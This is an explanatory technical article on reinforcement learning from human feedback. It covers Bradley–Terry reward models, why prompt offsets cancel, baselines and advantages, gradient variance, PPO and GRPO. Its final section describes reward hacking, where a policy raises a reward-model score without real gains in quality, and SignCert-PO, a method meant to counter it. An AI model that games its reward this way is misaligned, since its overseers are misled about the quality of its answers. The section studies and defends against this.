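# Scoring answers against an expected value or by raw reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback

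## How human comparisons become scores, and what an advantage adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores. A developer can train it on the score itself, called the raw reward, or on the advantage, which is the score minus the expected score, meaning what answers to the same prompt usually get.

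Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and game-playing agents. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted a reward to people's choices between one-to-two-second clips of an agent's behaviour, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the same approach on video games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

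### The three steps

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), shows the procedure clearly. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They started with a language model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. Given a prompt x, here the post, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y.

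First, they drew summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the human original, and asked a person which of two was better. Each such choice between two answers to the same prompt is an A/B comparison, and their public dataset contains 64,832 of them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had asked people for absolute scores instead, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

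Next they trained the reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. An answer gets one score, at its end, and the policy maximises that score minus a penalty:

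R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.69β. The average log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the answers close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

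Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. To save labour, they asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. Nobody in these pipelines compared answers to different prompts.

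### The Bradley–Terry loss

People disagree about answers. The labelers who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A reward model therefore has to predict how probable a choice is, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

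P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the scores, training minimises the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

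with y_w the answer that the person preferred and y_l the other one. Suppose the gap between two answers is 1. The model then predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 when a person does so and 1.31 when a person goes the other way. If 73 people in 100 choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. So the comparisons determine more than an order. They determine how far apart two answers to a prompt should lie.

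Ziegler and colleagues used a slightly different loss, because their labelers picked the best of four answers. The probability of picking an answer was e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e to the power of each of the four scores. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

The logistic form is an imperfect assumption about how people choose. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adjusts it by assuming that raters make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one option is far better. The unadjusted formula predicts near-certainty at large gaps, so its probabilities are less trustworthy at a gap of 4 or 5 than at a gap of 1.

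### Why the prompt offset cancels

Take any reward model r and add to its scores a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. Call this number a prompt offset. For two answers to the same prompt, the new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) satisfy

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry loss and the ranking of answers within a prompt depend only on such differences, so both stay exactly as they were.

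Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and state the result for a wider family of models that covers rankings of several answers. The best-of-four loss is also unchanged, because the factor e to the power c(x) appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that r and r′ pick the same winner from n answers to a prompt and score the same on every measure of pairwise accuracy.

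Collecting more A/B comparisons within single prompts would not make rewards comparable across prompts, because such comparisons leave one free additive constant for every prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. That constant is the same for all answers only if comparisons connect them all, directly or through a chain of intermediate answers. Similarly, if the members of two chess clubs play only among themselves, their games determine the rating gaps inside each club but not which club is stronger.

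A trained reward model still outputs a definite score for each answer, offset included. Because the same network scores every prompt, its offsets need not be random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, note that the average score of a model's answers to a prompt is formally "not identified" under Bradley–Terry training, but find that a simple linear model can predict a good part of it from the prompt alone. They offer two explanations, which they label speculation. A single scale may help the network generalise across prompts, and some answers, such as refusals, may get low scores on every prompt. Either way, the regularity comes from the network and the mix of training data, and no A/B comparison has tested it.

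Comparisons leave the offset c(x) undetermined, but other kinds of human feedback, such as absolute ratings, can determine it. If people mark answers from 0 to 4 and the reward model learns to reproduce the marks, a wrong offset makes every prediction for that prompt wrong by the same amount, which raises the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out this contrast between regression on ratings and training on pairs.

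### Two prompts, four answers

For example, a reward model might score two answers to a request for code 6 and 5, and two answers to a factual question 1 and 0.

Both gaps are 1, so in both cases the model predicts that 73% of people prefer the better answer. Yet the worse coding answer scores 4 points higher than the better factual answer. The logistic function converts that difference into a 98% preference for the worse coding answer, but no human comparison supports this figure. Subtracting 5 from both coding scores would give each prompt scores of 1 and 0. Adding 100 to both factual scores would put the factual answers far above the coding answers. All three sets of scores fit the A/B comparisons equally well.

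The 4 points might reflect a real difference, perhaps that this policy writes decent code but gets its facts wrong, or they might equally be an accident of training. We can't tell which from data on single prompts.

Real reward models show gaps like this. Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, trained a reward model on preference data covering 61 kinds of task. They expected similar score distributions for code generation and question answering, but found clearly different ones. Because coding answers score higher, they worried that a policy in training would carry habits from its coding answers into its answers to questions.

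### Expected reward, baseline and advantage

The obvious remedy is to judge each answer against others to the same prompt. Let π be some policy. The expected reward of a prompt is the mean score of that policy's answers to it:

V(x) = the average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π

The direct way to estimate it is to sample answers and average their scores. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used 32 answers per prompt. A baseline is any number that one subtracts from a score before using it, and most often it is an estimate of V(x). The advantage is the score minus the expected reward itself:

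A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

Peng and colleagues similarly define the advantage as the extra reward an answer earns beyond what is expected for its prompt.

If the policy gives each of the two answers to a prompt half the time, the expected reward is 5.5 for the coding prompt and 0.5 for the factual question. The advantages are then +0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. The 4-point mismatch disappears, as would a mismatch of any size, because adding c(x) to the scores raises r(x, y) and V(x) by the same amount. Reward models that differ only by c(x) fit the comparisons equally well and give the same advantages.

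The advantage is itself a raw score with a particular offset, c(x) = −V(x). It fixes the free constant by a rule: the policy's average must be zero on every prompt. Other rules would do the same job. Rafailov and colleagues use one in which the amount subtracted is

β log of the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over answers drawn from the starting model,

which they describe as a "soft" value function. It gives extra weight to high-scoring answers. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives each coding answer half the time, it comes to 5.62 where the plain mean is 5.5, and the two coding answers end up at +0.38 and −0.62. The gap is still 1.

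So subtracting the expected value adds no information about which of two answers to a prompt people prefer. The predicted preference is 73% before and after, and raw scores and exact advantages perform identically on a benchmark of A/B comparisons. The subtraction can change how noisy the policy's updates are in training, and it changes which answers rank highest when someone ranks answers to many prompts together.

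Subtracting the expected value has a drawback when scores are pooled across prompts. Advantages average to zero on every prompt by construction, so a policy that is excellent at code and poor at facts averages zero on both. If the 4 points were an accident, removing them only helps. If they reflected a true difference in quality, the subtraction removes that information too, and the A/B data can't show which is the case.

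The expected reward depends on the policy. If the policy improves until it gives the better coding answer 90% of the time, the expected reward rises from 5.5 to 5.9, and the advantages become +0.1 and −0.9. The answers and the reward model have not changed, so the difference between the two advantages is still 1. The better answer's advantage has fallen from +0.5 to +0.1 because the policy now usually produces that answer, and both values are correct for the same text under their respective policies.

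An advantage is measured against the expected reward of a particular policy, and the choice of policy varies. Peng and colleagues use the policy currently in training. Their comparison data came from a series of different models, so they reweight each answer by how much more or less probable the current policy makes it. Hasanaliyev and colleagues compute a separate expected reward for each of five language models on the same prompt, and compare them because they want to send each prompt to the model that will handle it best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtract the mean score of separately sampled answers, and stress that this mean depends on the model that wrote those answers and on its sampling settings.

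### One constant for all prompts

The developers of the early pipelines knew that comparisons leave the zero point free, and they fixed it by convention. The Atari work of 2018 rescaled its rewards every 100,000 steps to have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen by trial because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. The three language-model papers each did something similar:

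- Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and answers from the starting model. They wanted to keep the scale of the reward model consistent across training. In their online experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit, each time from a freshly initialised final layer.
- Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished reward model so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset had a mean score of 0.
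- Ouyang and colleagues gave the reason most explicitly. The loss does not change when the reward shifts, so before reinforcement learning they added a bias that set the mean score of their labelers' own demonstrations to 0.

Each convention gives a score of 0 a meaning. In the summarisation work, 0 is the average score of the human reference summaries. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the constant is the expected reward under the starting model, V(x), averaged over all prompts. Subtracting this constant does not give an advantage, because the same number is used for every prompt.

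*Direct Preference Optimization* describes the earlier practice as giving rewards a mean of zero "for all x", which could mean for each prompt separately. The three papers themselves describe a mean over the whole dataset.

Applying the same number to every score cannot correct offsets that differ. The four scores in the example have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.55, and the table shows how each treatment changes them. The advantages are again calculated on the assumption that the policy gives each answer half the time.

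| Answer | Raw score | Minus overall mean | Also divided by standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better code | 6 | +3 | +1.18 | +0.5 |
| Worse code | 5 | +2 | +0.78 | −0.5 |
| Better factual answer | 1 | −2 | −0.78 | +0.5 |
| Worse factual answer | 0 | −3 | −1.18 | −0.5 |

After either global treatment both coding answers are positive and both factual answers are negative. The worse code still beats the better factual answer.

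Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores no longer translate directly into preference probabilities. The gap within each prompt shrinks from 1 to 0.39, which implies a preference of 60%, whereas the people behind the data showed 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies determine the size of the gaps and leave only the offset open, so the Atari paper's claim that the scale of its rewards is arbitrary because the model learns only from comparisons is too strong. The policy need not get worse, because dividing every score by a number has the same effect on the KL-penalised objective as multiplying β by that number.

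The amount that a single constant left uncorrected probably depended on the mix of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues had one task, and every prompt was a Reddit post. The prompts for InstructGPT's reward model were far more varied. Of these, 45.6% asked for open-ended generation, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% called for brainstorming, and the rest ranged from chat to classification. Offsets have much more room to differ in such a mixture, though the paper's account of the method does not report mean scores by type of prompt.

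Global normalisation has remained in use since these papers. A common version, with the formula given in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), computes the mean and standard deviation from each batch of freshly sampled answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents an optional variant, from Ziegler and colleagues' code, that rescales the rewards in a batch and then adds their mean back, which leaves the zero point roughly where it was. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of RLHF with PPO standardise the reward before doing anything else with it. *REINFORCE++* (2025) standardises after the KL penalty instead, over batches of typically 1,024 or more, which are large enough that the mean and standard deviation are close to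 constant. These methods all use the same mean and standard deviation for every prompt in a batch, whereas *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), on image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt and likens this to subtracting a learned expected value.

The early language-model pipelines also learned such a value, but at a later stage, during PPO training. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that the policy can expect, and subtracts this prediction when it computes the update. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both started their critic from a copy of the reward model. The critic predicts the reward after the KL penalty, so its target differs a little from V(x) as defined above, but it does depend on the prompt. The global constant set the zero point of the scores, and the critic then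 corrected for each prompt during training.

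## What subtracting a baseline changes in training

Each adjustment to the policy's parameters depends on which few answers were sampled. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average adjustment, but it does change the gradient variance, which is how widely the adjustments scatter around that average.

### The average update

Write θ for the policy's parameters. For one prompt, the expected reward is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) r(x, y), and its slope with respect to θ shows how to change the parameters to raise it. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this slope is itself an average over the policy's own answers:

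policy gradient = average of r(x, y) g(x, y), where g(x, y) = ∇log π(y|x)

The vector g points in the direction that makes answer y more probable. An algorithm can therefore sample some answers, multiply each one's g by its reward, and get the right update on average. With a baseline b the average becomes

average of (r − b) g = average of r g − b × (average of g).

The last term is zero because the average of g is zero. That average is the sum of π ∇log π, which equals the sum of ∇π. This is the slope of the sum of all the probabilities, and since they always sum to 1, the slope is 0.

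This proof requires that, given the prompt, the baseline be independent of the answer whose update uses it (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). The baseline may still be random, or depend on the prompt or on other sampled answers. It may also change from step to step, as V(x) does when the policy improves.

The argument still holds with the KL penalty. The penalised reward R contains π, so differentiating it adds a term −β∇log π, but that term averages to zero for the same reason.

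### The best policy

The penalised objective also has the same solution with or without the subtraction. As Rafailov and colleagues derive it, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting b(x) from every score multiplies the numerator by exp(−b(x)/β) and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so π* stays the same.

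In the previous section's example, the two coding answers score 6 and 5, and the two factual answers score 1 and 0. If β = 1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time on both prompts. Training on raw scores or on advantages would lead to this same policy if it reached the exact optimum. In practice, training stops early and relies on samples, so noise affects the policy it produces.

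### Two prompts and one parameter

Suppose a policy chooses between two answers to a prompt and gives the better one with probability σ(θ), where θ is its only parameter. At θ = 0, it gives each answer half the time, and g, the derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to θ, is +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. Each sampled update is (score − baseline) × g.

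| Prompt | Subtracted | Update if it samples the better answer | Update if it samples the worse answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (6, 5) | nothing | 3 | −2.5 | 0.25 | 7.5625 |
| Coding | batch mean, 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |
| Coding | own mean, 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Factual (1, 0) | nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Factual | batch mean, 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |
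| Factual | own mean, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average update is 0.25 towards the better answer in every row. But with raw scores on the coding prompt, one sample of the worse answer moves the policy by 2.5 in the wrong direction, because its score of 5 is positive and therefore reinforces it. The typical error of a single sample is 2.75, or 11 times the average update, so it takes 121 samples to bring the error of their average down to 0.25. Subtracting the batch mean reduces the number of samples needed to 25.

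Subtracting the same batch mean makes the variance on the factual prompt 25 times larger, because its raw scores were already close to zero and subtracting 3 pushes them far below zero. The batch mean still helps overall, since the average variance across the two prompts falls from 3.81 to 1.56, but only a separate baseline for each prompt removes the noise on both. The variance falls to exactly zero in this example, but with more answers or unequal probabilities, some noise usually remains even when the baseline is exactly V(x).

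### The cost of a wrong baseline

In the table, the variance is always 0.25 × (b − V)². A baseline that is wrong by twice as much adds four times the variance. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) proves the general version of this rule. The variance of an update exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly

(average of ‖g‖²) × (b − b*)², where b* = (average of r ‖g‖²) / (average of ‖g‖²).

The best baseline, b*, is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each answer's gradient vector. Answers with longer vectors move the parameters further, so the baseline has to fit their rewards more closely. With only two answers, each equally likely, the vectors have the same length, so b* equals V(x).

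The expected reward V(x) and the optimal baseline b* differ once the policy prefers one answer. Suppose it gives the better coding answer 90% of the time. Then g is +0.1 for the better answer and −0.9 for the worse one, because the update is larger when the policy samples an answer it considered unlikely. The expected reward is 5.9, but b* is only 5.1. With raw scores, the variance is 2.34. Subtracting b* reduces it to zero, and subtracting V(x) reduces it to 0.058, a drop of about 98%.

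On the factual prompt with the same 90/10 policy, V(x) is 0.9 and b* is 0.1. Using raw scores amounts to a baseline of 0, which happens to be much closer to b* than V(x) is, and gives a variance of 0.0009. Subtracting the exact expected reward raises the variance to 0.058. Subtraction reliably reduces noise when prompt offsets are large compared with the differences between answers, but it can add noise when they are small.

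Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, give a bound in terms of V(x), which is easier to estimate than b*:

gradient variance ≤ variance with b = V(x) + Φ × (mean squared error of b) + L × |bias of b|

Here Φ is the average of ‖g‖², the errors are measured from V(x), and L is a constant that depends on how reward and ‖g‖² vary together. Zhang and colleagues argue that Φ is enormous for a model with billions of parameters, so small errors in the baseline become large errors in the update. They conclude that a slightly biased baseline with a small squared error is better than an unbiased but noisy one. ("Biased" here means that the baseline is off on average as an estimate of V(x). The policy gradient stays unbiased as long as the baseline is independent of the answer.) The bound supports this conclusion, but they overstate the result when they call the first term the theoretical minimum,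 because in the 90/10 coding example that term is 0.058 and b* achieves zero.

Does the difference between V(x) and b* matter for real language models? Han and Hu think it may, because ‖g‖² grows with the length of an answer and length tends to correlate with reward. Computing b* exactly requires the gradient norm of every sampled answer, which *DORA* (2026) describes as generally impractical. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, replace it with a quantity that the policy has already computed while writing. For each token it is

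1 − 2 × (probability of the chosen token) + (sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens),

which is near 0 when the policy was almost certain of the token. They add it up along each answer and use the running totals as weights, which gives a separate baseline at each token position. On reasoning tasks, their method with four answers per prompt matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. That is good evidence that the weighting can matter when answers are long. The rewards in those tasks came at the end of long chains of reasoning, and the gain for short chat answers could well be smaller. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a similar baseline for rewards that include the KL penalty, which brings in an additional covariance term.

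### Variation between prompts and within them

The four scores in the example, 6, 5, 1 and 0, have a variance of 6.5. Of this, 6.25 comes from the difference between the two prompts' means and 0.25 from differences between answers to the same prompt. The policy can learn which answer to prefer only from the differences between answers to the same prompt. Han and Hu write the policy gradient for a prompt as the covariance between r and g over the answers to that prompt. If all the answers get the same score, the covariance is zero, whether the score is 0 or 100.

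So the 6.25 adds only noise if it reaches the update, and subtracting each prompt's mean removes it. Peng and colleagues worry that higher scores for code would make a policy carry its coding habits over to other tasks. The offset can't cause this through the average update, where it cancels for each prompt, but it could through noise, because the prompts share parameters and a large random push from a coding answer also disturbs the factual ones. Critic error and clipping, discussed below, are other possible causes.

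No baseline removes all the variation between prompts, however. Different prompts call for different changes to the parameters, and a batch contains only some of them. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two sources. For a batch of B answers, with m answers to each prompt,

covariance of the update = (1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b,

where Σ_w is the covariance of sampled updates within a prompt and Σ_b is the covariance of the prompts' average updates. A baseline leaves every prompt's average update alone, so it can shrink Σ_w but not Σ_b. The way to reduce the second term is to put more prompts in the batch.

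Choi and colleagues used OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to compare batches with one answer per prompt against batches of the same total size with eight. Both used the same baselines, computed beforehand from eight separate answers. The batches with eight answers per prompt had higher gradient variance throughout, and the gap was larger for a mixture of task types than for mathematics alone. Sampling many answers per prompt can improve the baseline, but it leaves room for fewer prompts in a batch of the same size, which by itself raises gradient variance.

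### The path that learning takes

Two baselines can give equally noisy updates and still lead to different final policies. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when the agent picks an unlikely option, and compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below b*, which have the same variance by the squared-error rule. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option with a reward of 0.7.

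When the baseline is low, nearly every reward is above it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. It can then settle on one option before trying the best one. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. In a simpler problem with two options, whose rewards were 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1, so both rewards were above it. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs converged to the option with reward 0. Training on raw scores of 6 and 5 for the coding prompt puts a policy in a similar position, because both scores are above zero.

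They also proved that, in a three-option problem, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong option while a noisier baseline always leads to the right one. The expected reward does well by this standard because it tends to lie above b* as the policy improves (5.9 versus 5.1 in the coding example), which makes the agent slower to commit to an option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that natural policy gradient with the expected reward as its baseline converges to the best policy, although the variance of its updates stays unbounded. It concludes that the baseline helps in this setting by making updates less aggressive.

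These proofs cover small problems and an algorithm that language-model training seldom uses. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable convergence result in the two-option case. Still, the work shows that a baseline can affect training in ways that gradient variance doesn't capture.

### A second subtraction when PPO already has a critic

Standard RLHF with PPO already subtracts an expected value from the reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) writes the advantage of each token as approximately the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point in the answer. If a developer also subtracted a prompt baseline b(x) from the reward before PPO starts, a perfect critic would lower its predictions by b(x), and every advantage would stay the same. Any effect of the extra subtraction must come from an imperfect critic or from a step that treats large and small numbers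 differently.

The critic is least accurate early on. If it starts by predicting 3 for every prompt, the updates are as noisy as in the batch-mean rows of the table until it learns that coding prompts earn 5.5 and factual ones 0.5. If the reward already has a mean of zero on each prompt, a critic that predicts 0 is accurate from the start and only has to track changes in the policy. When the policy reaches 90/10 on the coding prompt, the mean centred reward is 0.4, compared with a raw mean of 5.9. Zhang and colleagues note that critics also make systematic errors on unfamiliar prompts, so centring the reward might still help after the early steps. But a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model may already encode much of each prompt's offset, in which case centring would help less.

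Clipping can turn the same critic error into an update in the wrong direction. PPO takes several steps on one batch of answers and weights each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Its objective uses the smaller of the ratio times the advantage and the same product with the ratio clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose the policy gave the better and worse coding answers probabilities of 50/50 when it wrote the batch, and has since moved to 70/30. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, and ε is 0.2. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, both answers have moved past the limit in the intended direction, so neither contributes and the update is zero. If the critic still predicts 0, the advantages are 6 and 5. The better answer again contributes nothing, but the worse answer does contribute, because its advantage is now positive and its ratio is below the upper limit. The average update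 is −1.05, which moves the policy back towards the worse answer.

Han and Hu explain that, in general, once an algorithm clips, truncates or masks the ratios, the weighted average of g is no longer zero, so adding a constant to the reward changes the average update. Subtracting the mean reward of the answers sampled for the prompt removes this dependence on the constant. Even then, a separate bias generally remains if the algorithm clips the ratios token by token.

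Some pipelines divide the reward by a running standard deviation computed over recent answers to all prompts. Division alone shrinks the gap between two answers to 0.39, as in the previous section. If the developer subtracts each prompt's mean first, the standard deviation falls from 2.55 to 0.5 and division widens the gap to 2. When the pipeline applies the KL penalty after this step, the two versions have different optimal policies. With β = 1 and a 50/50 starting model, the best policy gives the better answer 60% of the time without the subtraction and 88% with it. The subtraction in effect makes the KL penalty about five times weaker. Anyone comparing raw and centred rewards in such a pipeline has to adjust β to avoid attributing the effect of a weaker penalty to centring.

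Whitening similarly rescales the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. With an accurate critic, the example's advantages are ±0.5, whitening turns them into ±1, and the average update is 0.5. With a critic that predicts 3 everywhere, the standard deviation is 2.55 and the average update is 0.1, a fifth as large, because differences between prompts account for most of the standard deviation. Whitening also makes the update for one prompt depend on the others in the batch. The worse coding answer gets a negative value in a coding-only batch and a positive one in a mixed batch.

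### When the objective itself changes

All of this assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose instead that a network takes the finished coding answer as input and predicts a reward of 5.9 for the better answer and 5.1 for the worse one. The remainders are +0.1 and −0.1, and the average update drops from 0.25 to 0.05. Perfect predictions would reduce every update to zero, so a more accurate prediction of this kind makes a worse baseline.

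Choi and colleagues faced this problem because they predict the expected reward from the policy's internal activations, including activations recorded after it has written an answer. They sample two answers to each prompt and use the activations from one to compute the baseline for the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer it is subtracted from. PPO's critic also uses part of the answer, but it computes the baseline for each token only from earlier tokens, so the baseline doesn't depend on the token itself.

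A milder case is a baseline equal to the mean reward of a group of sampled answers, including the one being scored. Han and Hu show that with G answers, this baseline multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation has a larger effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method without a critic, computes

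(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ),

as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) writes it, with a small δ to avoid dividing by zero. Consider two prompts with two answers each. On one prompt the scores differ by 0.1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 52% of people prefer the better answer. On the other they differ by 4, and 98% do. After the division both pairs become +1 and −1, and the policy learns as much from a near-tie as from a clear preference.

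Subtracting a constant from each prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal policy, but dividing them by their standard deviation does, because it gives every prompt its own effective KL penalty. The standard deviation also changes during training, since it depends on the current policy. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean and, according to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), drops both the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's normalisation by length.

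### What subtraction cannot repair

A positive advantage means only that an answer scored better than expected. *CoRPO* (2025) objects that, with graded rewards and the group mean as the baseline, incorrect answers get a positive advantage whenever they score above that mean, and suggests that this may make training worse. But raw scores give the same average update, so the baseline isn't the source of any bias here. Moving probability from terrible answers to bad ones does raise the expected reward. The objection is stronger when a batch contains few answers and none of them is good.

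Wrong rankings are a more serious problem. Suppose the reward model gives the better coding answer 5 and the worse one 6. After the subtraction, the better answer has an advantage of −0.5, and the average update is −0.25. No baseline can correct the average update, because it depends on the difference between the two scores, which has the wrong sign. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this dependence explicitly. When the baseline is the mean score of the other sampled answers, an answer's advantage equals the average difference between its score and each of theirs.

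A poor baseline can also give an answer's score the wrong sign. For example, subtracting the batch mean gives the worse coding answer a score of +2. This error averages out over many samples, but a ranking error doesn't.

Such errors are common on difficult comparisons. The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect small differences in content and are unaffected by differences in style. Xu and colleagues report that a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 46.6% of pairs correctly on the hard part of RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it judges, reached 78.9%.

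In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a training method called SignCert-PO. Reward hacking occurs when the reward-model score rises but the quality it should measure does not. They assume that it often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad answers more probable. SignCert-PO estimates how easily the sign of each advantage could flip.

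The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features, r = w·h plus a constant. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change in the weights w that would bring an answer's advantage to zero:

Δ = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's mean features)

The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the mean has Δ = 0.25. If ε is 0.1, the answer keeps 60% of its advantage. If ε is 0.5, the factor is −1, so the policy learns the opposite of what the reward model indicated. The method resets ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of answers gets a negative factor. In one set of tests, that fraction was 40%.

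A stronger "gold" model stood in for human judges as the measure of true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model was trained on those labels. The policy was then trained against the smaller model, and the gold model judged the result. The gold model was Skywork's for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer. TL;DR is the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues, and AlpacaFarm is a benchmark of general instructions. The last column shows the best of three earlier methods for countering reward hacking.

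| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

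Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO subtract the same group mean, so the difference in their results comes from SignCert-PO's reweighting. On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO, which uses the subtraction alone, left both policies worse than they were before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues also found that under Dr. GRPO, the smaller reward model and the gold model gave advantages opposite signs more often as training went on, and the smaller model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60%.

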